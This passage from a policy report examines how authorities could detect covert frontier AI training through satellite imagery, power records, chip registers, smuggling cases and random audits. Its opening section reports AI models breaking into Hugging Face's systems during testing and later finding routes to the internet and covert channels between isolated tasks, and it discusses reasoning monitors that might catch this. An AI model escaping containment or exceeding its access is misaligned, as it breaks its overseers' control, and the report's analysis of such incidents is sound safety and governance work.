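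The timing of the search also matters. When Von Arx and Byrd found the wiki in late August, the Hugging Face break-in had been public for a month, and people had good reason to look for stray agents. If no known developer had ever had such an accident, the one person who saw a secret developer's messages on an obscure wiki might have kept dismissing them as spam.

### Keeping the model offline

The main reply to the argument from use is that a careful developer can choose uses that leave little evidence. It can keep the model on computers with no internet connection and show the output only to trusted staff. It then gives up income from trading and anonymous sales and can't use the model to break into other systems, but it can still use it for AI research if it has other funding. Governments have budgets and large companies have other products, so this restraint would be hardest for a small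 group that needed the model to pay for itself.

A developer can also keep most of its training off the live internet, and OpenAI has now done something close to this for reasons unrelated to secrecy. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October 2026, describes moving the training and evaluation of its frontier models into offline environments. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models now work with a stored copy of the web instead of the live one. An agent can still practise looking things up, but its searches of stored pages do not reach anyone else's server, and its edits to a stored wiki do not appear on the real one.

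This is a sensible safety measure, and it would be perverse to ask developers to let their agents loose so that outsiders can find them. But it narrows the channel that revealed the German wiki, and a hidden developer could do the same. Gathering the stored pages would involve a lot of downloading, but crawlers for search engines and archives do that constantly, and anyone can obtain large existing collections of web pages.

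Better internal monitoring has the same side effect. OpenAI had software that could check its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. If so, OpenAI could have stopped them, and Hugging Face would have had no intrusion to report.

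The channel has not closed completely. When OpenAI tested the new barriers with its strongest models, they found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks meant to be separate. If a well-funded company with a large security team still finds gaps, a small secret project may well have some that it doesn't know about. An authority could reasonably pay people to keep searching the web for stray agents, since two researchers managed it without official help. But the search would succeed only if the developer made a mistake and somebody recognised the result.

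## Power, heat and buildings as evidence of a training run

A data centre uses power and gives off heat whether or not anyone sells the model it trains. Outsiders can therefore search for the site by looking for its electricity supply, cooling equipment or construction work. Satellites can pick out most data centres with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s or more, but a developer with the equivalent of 1,000 could break the strictest proposed ban in a month.

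Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. One H100 draws 700 watts, which Scher and colleagues note is about as much as an average American home. The servers and network around it need power too, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the total for 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten round this to one kilowatt per chip, or 10 MW for a site with 10,000. Unlike CFC-11, heat also comes from many lawful sources, such as smelters, hospitals and declared data centres.

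### How researchers look for data centres

Epoch AI runs the largest public search for AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, staff usually start from company announcements, news stories and existing databases, then turn to satellite images and building permits. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. When staff read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

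The cooling equipment also gives an idea of a site's size. Epoch AI estimates the power that the computers use as

computer power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the staff counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, the staff mistook another kind of cooling equipment for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

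As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. A year earlier the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled more than 500 systems from public data and estimated that they made up 10% to 20% of the total.

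These percentages are a poor guide to the chance of finding a hidden facility. Epoch AI prioritizes big, recent sites and has not tried to find everything, so a government with more money and legal powers should do better. But most of the owners were not hiding, and many had announced their projects or applied for permits under their own names.

Some large data centres are hard to recognise even when no one is trying to hide them. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. It also warns that sites below 100 MW, which are less likely to make the news, could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

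*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, concludes that satellite images are better for following a known project than for finding an unknown one. It compares companies' statements with what was on the ground. In April 2025, the developer of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. But an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August.

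Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so an authority may notice a new site before any training starts there. The authority gets no such warning if a developer puts chips in an existing building. Once a site is running, little changes outside except the cars in the car park.

Aerial photographs are more useful when observers have a figure to compare them with. In Memphis, Tennessee, local officials had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre. By April 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. Outsiders had a legal limit and a way to measure against it, as they did with Volkswagen's cars, but they also knew where the data centre was.

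### What gives a site away at each size

Most of the published analysis of smaller sites comes from Koopmanschap and Barten. They asked at what size each detection method stops working, assuming the owner makes no special effort to hide the site.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else the same equipment appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mainly much larger buildings |
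| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small outdoor air-conditioning units | Commercial buildings of every kind |

Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, about the size of a large supermarket. Cooling towers become economic only above 5 to 10 MW of heat, far more than an ordinary building of that size has to remove. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building with a large array of towers is therefore unusual enough to investigate. The array has to be large because 3% of a million small buildings would still be 30,000 buildings with at least one tower.

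The chillers for a thousand H100s are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad, and they would look ordinary on a mid-sized building. A hundred H100s and their supporting equipment fit inside a 12-metre shipping container. The container needs a few outdoor units like those of an ordinary air-conditioning system, and 43% of US commercial buildings have packaged air conditioning of that kind.

Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures still show only the outside of the building. A state can also close its airspace to aircraft and drones, but it cannot stop a satellite from passing overhead.

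The 10 MW threshold is based largely on a single test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to recognise data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten report its results. The program found every data centre in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are invisible. A program that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's detection limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on one piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. However, the reasoning about cooling equipment supports the same general conclusion without depending on Clymer's sample.

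### Which violations fit in a small building

Whether a 10 MW detection limit is good enough depends on how much training a developer can do below it. Suppose that each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed. Then

training time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

Ten thousand chips together do 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. One thousand chips reach 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

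The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the strictest proposed ban, which starts at 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the limit at 10^25. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, both set it at 10^27.

| Ban starts at | Proposal | H100s to reach it in 29 days | H100s to reach it in a year | Power for the one-year run |
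|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 1,000 | 80 | 80 kW |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10,000 | 800 | 800 kW |
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 80,000 | 80 MW |

A developer willing to wait a year could break the 10^24 limit with a container of chips, and the 10^25 limit with a building that has as much cooling equipment as a hotel. Satellites would probably find neither. Only breaking a limit of 10^27 would require a facility well above the minimum size satellites can find, whether or not the developer was in a hurry.

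The ban that is easiest to police from space would also forbid the least. A ban starting at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed even Grok 4's training run, the largest known. (Both proposals would require licences from 10^25 FLOP.) Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model, shows how much a developer can do with a modest cluster. Unemployment Labs estimated that it used 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, which do about as much work as 5,000 to 7,500 H100s. The chips may have been part of a much larger data centre, but a building that housed only them could have been too small for satellites to find reliably.

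Part of the difficulty is that cooling equipment shows how fast a site can compute, while most of the bans limit total computation. A 1 MW building could be just under a limit in March and well over it in December with no visible change to its roof. Both Aguirre, and Miotti and colleagues, also propose limits on speed, which are easier to compare with a photograph. Miotti and colleagues would forbid clusters faster than 10^19 operations a second, or about 10,000 H100s, which is almost exactly the size at which satellite detection starts to work well. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher.

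Better chips will make any fixed limit harder to police. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of power for its computers, or about 840 per megawatt. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. A 10 MW site with the later mix of chips would have about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 8,400.

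*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a similar figure for the rise in chip performance per watt, about 1.6-fold a year. After five years at that rate, a 10 MW site could do ten times as much work and reach 10^26 FLOP in a month. A treaty that restricted chip development would slow this trend, but it would have to take effect before the better chips were widely available.

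### What electricity records add

Electricity companies know which customers use a lot of power day and night. Most offices and shops use much less at night, while a data centre's load stays high, so an unexplained steady load is worth investigating. Searching these records requires the electricity company's cooperation and, in practice, usually the state's too.

An investigator looking for a site that draws 10 MW would have a manageable but mixed list of candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. The US also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some using as much as 500 MW, as well as smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. The search is hopeless at 100 kW, because millions of American businesses use roughly that much power.

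Training has an electrical pattern of its own. According to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), demand looks flat from hour to hour, but a single server's power use can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds, and all the servers in the run change together. A cold-storage warehouse would not normally do that. An hourly electricity record would not show these changes, so an investigator would need a much faster meter on the right power line. The pattern is therefore more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding one.

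A data centre that generates its own power can train AI without a large electricity bill, and such sites are not unusual. Connecting to the grid can take years, so developers who want to start sooner consider off-grid power, which *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* analyses for AI across the continental United States. Koopmanschap and Barten consider private generation a serious weakness of power monitoring at any scale. It does leave other evidence, since large gas turbines are visible from the air, and xAI's neighbours discovered its turbines that way.

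Scher and colleagues expect that once someone notices an abnormal load, inspecting the site in person should be straightforward. That seems right if a private company is cheating and the government wants the treaty to work. If the government itself runs the hidden facility, it controls both the electricity records and access to the site.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise treats satellite and infrared images mainly as leads for inspectors to follow up. Combining images with power records should catch some sites that either alone would miss, such as a data centre in a building that looks like an ordinary factory but uses far too much electricity for one. Combining them helps least with small sites, which stand out in neither.

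Ground sensors can detect vibration and noise from cooling machinery, even at an underground site. But they have to be nearby, so someone must already suspect a particular location.

### Concealed sites and the seabed

All these estimates are less certain if the owner is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They offer this as a rough judgement and say that researchers have not studied active concealment enough. The number of unaccounted-for chips limits the size of any hidden cluster.

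In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered whether a state could secretly carry out a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed. They concluded that a rich state probably could if it put secrecy ahead of cost and speed, but that it would have easier options on land.

Underwater data centres already exist on a much smaller scale. Microsoft kept one with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands in Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and ended the project in 2024. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. The capsule used 240 kW and had none of the graphics chips developers use to train large models. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 MW, more than 600 times as much power as the capsule.

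Existing undersea cables can carry that much power, and the sea provides the cooling. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a fault about every half hour. Many network faults require a person to unplug a part and clean it or plug it back in, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. The state would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep bringing capsules to the surface.

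Once the underwater data centre was running, its heat would be hard to detect from above. Satellites have tracked warm water for 100 km from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant is about 30 times as powerful and releases its water at the surface. In most open coastal water, Teague and colleagues expect the warming above an underwater data centre to be smaller than natural variations of 0.3 to 0.5 °C.

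The electrical transformers in a seabed data center would hum at 100 or 120 Hz, and an underwater microphone might hear them from 5 to 20 km away. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar sound, so investigators would probably need sonar images of the seabed to confirm the source.

Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site would need. Most carry transponders that report their position, and satellite radar can help identify a ship that has switched its transponder off. Only a few large shipyards can build the capsules. Frequent repairs would also bring ships back to the same place. Somebody has to be watching at the time to detect any of this, and a state could have laid its cable before a treaty came into force.

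Teague and colleagues think a data centre would be easier to hide in a mine or an ordinary industrial building than on the seabed, since technicians could reach the equipment and deliveries would look normal. An authority with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it on searching warehouses than on searching the seabed.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also divide the work among many buildings, each too small to attract attention. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates chips in several places, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute their own chips and no central body is in charge. A secret project would normally be distributed, since volunteers would have to know about a decentralised one.

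Usually each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data. The sites periodically combine the changes to their copies and continue training from the result. In a normal data centre, the chips exchange updates constantly over extremely fast connections. Newer methods can reduce this communication by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. A start-up trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, across several continents and combined the copies only once every 38 minutes.

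Using several sites is not suspicious in itself. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. *PowerScale* (2026) describes training across several sites as emerging standard practice for large AI projects, since single sites often can't get enough electricity. However, each of these data centres is big, openly owned and visible in satellite images.

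*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines the more worrying case, in which every site is below the draft treaty's 16-H100 reporting limit. Rahman, like the treaty's drafters, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The study simulates such training and concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold this way. Monitoring heat and electricity would not find the sites. Monitoring internet traffic probably wouldn't help much either, because the sites would exchange so little data.

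The simulation goes far beyond what anyone has publicly demonstrated. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of 10^25. It produced Covenant-72B, which matched the quality of Llama 2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023. Several of the simulation's central assumptions come from experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model, and combining more copies wastes more of the work. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the numbers very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. A violation of the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP, is harder to dismiss, because the largest published run already used about half that much.

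*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls distributed training the strongest sceptical argument against controlling AI through its hardware. It warns that if the methods keep improving, authorities could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade. Kryś and colleagues are less pessimistic about hardware controls in general. They argue that distributed training changes where the chips can be, but a developer still needs as many of them.

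A training run spread across many sites may need more power than one at a single site, since training over slow connections is less efficient. It also needs more buildings, purchases and technicians. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary of Rahman's work, therefore concludes that the project would be highly unlikely to stay secret. MIRI would add a memory limit to the treaty's definition of a cluster, so that any site with more high-speed memory than 16 H100s would have to register. Developers could then put less of a model at each unregistered site, so they would need about five times as many sites. According to the summary, this would nearly double the cost of cheating, while the full study puts the increase at about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

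The argument that somebody would talk is strongest for the largest projects. The summary describes a scenario in which technicians visit tens of thousands of sites, and the full study gives a figure of hundreds or thousands for a frontier-scale model. A run just above 10^24 FLOP would need far fewer sites, and a small team might be able to look after them all. Rahman concludes that authorities could restore effective monitoring by combining registers of chips with informants, inspections and ordinary intelligence work. The smallest violations would involve few people who could talk and no unusual buildings to inspect, so detecting them would depend mainly on a good register of chips.

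## Counting chips and checking declared data centres

A developer that never sells its model still has to buy or rent chips, and very few companies can make them. An authority could follow every advanced chip from the factory to a data centre and look for any that go missing. It would not need a copy of the model or have to recognise a building from the air. But public counts of chips are far too rough to reveal a small covert cluster, and smugglers have already got hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents past US export controls. A chip in a declared facility can also do forbidden work, so the authority has to check what each chip is doing as well as where it is.

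### From the factory to the register

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a narrow supply chain for AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that frontier chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

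With so few factories, inspectors could record each chip as it is made and keep a running balance:

missing chips = chips made − chips found in declared facilities − chips known to be scrapped

Koopmanschap and Barten outline a system that would record each chip as it is tested, packaged and installed. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. If this worked, no new chips could reach a hidden facility, and the authority would only have to search for chips made before the agreement.

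*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because a developer can spread its training over many sites. A thousand chips divided among fifty warehouses might not stand out in any of them, but a count against the register would still be a thousand chips short.

After installation, inspectors could use cameras to check that the chips stay in place, or the chips could report their own location. For instance, a server at a known place could send a chip a message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. Several servers can narrow down the area. But someone who extracted the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity could let another device answer in its place.

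The main supply outside this chain is Chinese. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory. If it used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even 1% would be far more than the 1,000 H100s with which a developer could break the strictest proposed ban in a month, so the register would need to cover China's factories too.

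### Twenty million chips

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. The unit is probably H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI's other estimates imply a similar world total in that unit. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million have other owners.

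Those 4.5 million belong to other owners, which Epoch AI says include smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses and research laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, has 850 MW of data centre capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it isn't evidence that one exists. A single site with a million H100s would need more than a gigawatt of power and would be hard to miss in satellite images, but a thousand sites with a thousand H100s each would be much harder to find.

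The count cannot show whether such sites exist. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from what chip companies earned, then divides the chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It does not record where the chips are, and it leaves out chips that the makers have not sold. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its failure to subtract Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. The mistake had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is about as much as Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for.

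| Ban starts at | H100s to reach it in 29 days | Share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 0.005% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 5% |

An official register would use serial numbers and inspections instead of sales figures, so it should be much more accurate. But it could rule out a one-month violation of the 10^24 limit only if no more than about one chip in 20,000 were unaccounted for.

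The stock is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google, doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Those three months of shipments from one supplier equal about a tenth of the 20.2 million.

### Smuggled chips

US export controls already require sellers to know where their most advanced chips are going. Even so, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

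Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations had described as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have arrived, then increased it on the assumption that only about a quarter of diversion comes to light, which gave 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by the amount each one sells, which gave 700,000. The estimate that a third of corporate frauds are discovered influenced the assumed detection rate, so the rate is little new evidence of how well smugglers hide.

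Some of the evidence comes from subtracting one count from another, as a register would. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* similarly compares customs records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

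Smugglers can also use fakes to hide missing hardware. According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, people linked to the server maker Super Micro arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers, many of which were then sent to China in unmarked boxes. Prosecutors allege that the group filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff. In August 2025 those staff recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, security cameras filmed a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and an associate using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

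Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant is at large. The company isn't charged. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers held about 141,000 H100-equivalents. A single cluster of that size could reach 10^25 FLOP in about two days.

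New smuggling cases keep appearing. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia B300 chips, and described a senior Nvidia manager as the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly reached China. In October US authorities arrested a California company owner accused of helping smuggle more than $300 million of servers (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). If the charges in Taiwan are true, a register would also have to guard against the chipmakers' own staff.

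An international register would have some advantages over export controls. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so smugglers only have to get them across the border. If China joined an agreement, its own police would be looking for the smugglers too. However, journalists can count the dealers now because the dealers advertise. Under a ban, the market would probably be smaller but harder to measure.

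### Rented chips

A developer can also stay off the register of owners by renting chips. The chips are where they should be and belong to a known company, but an outsider can't tell who is using them. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes a newer count that estimates use, but only for five of the largest developers.

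Renting chips makes a small violation much cheaper. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s (one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $2 million, compared with $31 million to buy a thousand chips. A developer could split the order among several cloud companies and shell companies.

The obvious remedy is to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks must. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include this. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access partly does this, but it covers only Chinese clients.

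That month the US also announced that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer had its headquarters in the US, EconoTimes reports. But the location of a buyer's headquarters doesn't reliably show who will use the chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies based in the US leasing or selling advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

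### Hidden work on declared chips

Even if every chip is in the right building, the operator could run a forbidden training job and describe it as something else. Researchers have proposed a sequence of checks to prevent this, each covering a weakness in the others.

The operator first records every job, including which chips ran it, when, and with what program and data. It then calculates a short code called a hash from each record and gives it to the inspectors at once. If the operator later changed a record, it would no longer match the hash the inspectors hold. The hash does not reveal the record's contents, so the operator can keep the record private until inspectors ask to check it.

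Inspectors then add up the chip-hours. A facility with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use 0.8% of them, and a run of 10^25 would use 8%. Inspectors could rule out the smaller run from the totals alone only if the operator accounted for more than 99% of the year's chip-hours, including those when chips were idle or broken. The operator could also exaggerate how long lawful jobs take. If a job needs 900 chip-hours and the operator records 1,000, it has 100 left for something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore lists estimating more accurately how fast a job should run as a problem that still needs work.

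Next, inspectors rerun a sample of the recorded work on computers that both sides trust. For a training job, they could start from one saved copy of the weights, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy, allowing for small numerical differences between chips. Rerunning can expose a false record, but not work that the operator never recorded.

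Network and power measurements help fill that gap. A network tap copies the data passing between chips, so inspectors can check whether the traffic matches the records. Power meters can show that supposedly idle chips are busy. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a capable state could probably disguise one kind of work as another if inspectors had only power readings.

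The same study suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, each group of 128 chips could have fast connections inside the group but a very slow connection to the rest. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's answers, but not the updates that chips normally exchange during training. Training methods designed for slow connections would make this limit less effective.

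Human inspectors support all the other checks. They count the chips, look for tampering, make sure no cable bypasses the taps, and watch who enters the building. If doubts remain, they can have the chips switched off and confirm that they stay off.

### The arithmetic of random checks

Inspectors need to rerun very little of the recorded work. Suppose the operator of the 10,000-chip facility secretly uses 1,000 chips for 29 days, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP, and records the work as something lawful. Each server holds eight chips, and the operator files one record per server per hour. Over the 29 days, the operator files 870,000 records, of which 10% are false.

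If inspectors choose n records at random and a rerun always exposes a false one, their chance of catching the operator is

1 − 0.9^n

Ten checks give a 65% chance, twenty give 88%, and 44 give 99%. Those 44 checks cover about 0.005% of the records. The same formula applied to independent product testers, but here one authority can choose how many checks to run.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false records. If the operator instead used 80 chips for a year, only 0.8% of the records would be false, and inspectors would need about 570 checks for the same 99% chance. They would also need more checks if reruns missed some forgeries: 228 instead of 44 in the original example if a rerun missed a false record four times out of five. If the operator found a forgery that always passed, no number of reruns would detect it.

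Checks would also produce false alarms. If one honest record in a thousand fails because of a hardware error, an honest facility that faces 44 checks a month has a 4% chance of at least one failure, and 500 such facilities would produce about 22 suspects a month. Inspectors could then test another 100 records from each suspect. An honest facility would usually pass them all, while the cheating facility in the example would fail about ten.

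The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the two sides agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch. Each step would reveal more information until they could tell whether the mismatch came from an error or from cheating. Without such a procedure, a cheat could dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, or a series of innocent faults could destroy the agreement.

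### Tests that the operator can see coming

Random checks work only if the operator files its records before it knows which ones inspectors will choose. If it knew the 44 in advance, it could make those accurate and falsify the rest. Volkswagen had this advantage in the official emissions tests.

The alleged Super Micro scheme exploited the same weakness. The group knew an inspection was coming and what the inspectors would look at, so it prepared boxes, labels and serial numbers. If all 2,107 servers were fake, counting them added nothing, and the inspectors would have learned more by asking someone to switch on one server chosen on the spot.

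Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a place they suspect. These inspections are most useful at short notice. An operator needs days to fill a warehouse with replicas but only moments to stop a forbidden training job, although it would still have to explain the hashes it had already filed.

An operator can also practise against a copy of the monitoring equipment and attack the real one only when it has a method that works. But it has to beat every check every time, because being caught once would reveal the secret. The working draft's rule for deterrence is that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. Even imperfect checks can therefore be useful, provided somebody will impose the penalty.

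### What inspectors could use today

MIRI's *Summary* of the *Mechanisms* study, published in March 2026, says that inspectors could start the simplest checks, counting chips and installing cameras, almost immediately if states let them in. Most of the more technical checks need further development.

| Part of the system | Stage of development |
|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras, access control | Possible with current technology |
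| Rerunning declared work | Needs a computing facility that rival states both trust |
| Network taps | Could use existing parts, but the full system still needs design and testing |
| Power sensors and analysis | Needs sensors, tamper-proofing and better models of normal work |
| Security features inside chips | Some exist, but they are not secure enough against a determined state |
| Secure monitoring processor added to existing chips | One version would take under two years to design and test |

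Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is also optimistic about the long run, but predicts that states could evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

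Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared facilities, because an authority can cut the power if it can't verify the work. Cutting the power would safeguard a ban, but it would also stop lawful work. States would be more likely to accept an agreement that lets hospitals and businesses keep using their chips, and such an agreement needs the technical checks.

### Secrecy, cost and old chips

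AI companies will object that inspectors could steal their models, data or customers' conversations. The working draft proposes keeping confidential data inside the monitored facility. Inspectors would hold only hashes, and the reruns would happen on isolated computers that report an agreed result, such as whether a record was accurate. Harack and colleagues designed their proposals for even more sensitive cases, including military and intelligence work. These designs are reasonable, but spies could exploit any added equipment, and nobody has yet shown that the designs would protect both sides' secrets from a determined attack.

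According to the draft, governments and companies are likely to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%. Random sampling makes this plausible, since 44 reruns a month need hardly any computing power. Guards, sensors and secure buildings would probably cost more than the reruns, especially at small sites.

Older chips lack the security features that some proposals rely on. Inspectors could attach taps and sensors to them instead, but Koopmanschap and Barten say it is unclear whether such devices can cover every case. The fallback is to replace the chips or switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave ordinary processors and gaming chips out of their analysis. MIRI considers most of these too weak to need monitoring now, but expects states to revise the list of monitored chips as training methods improve.

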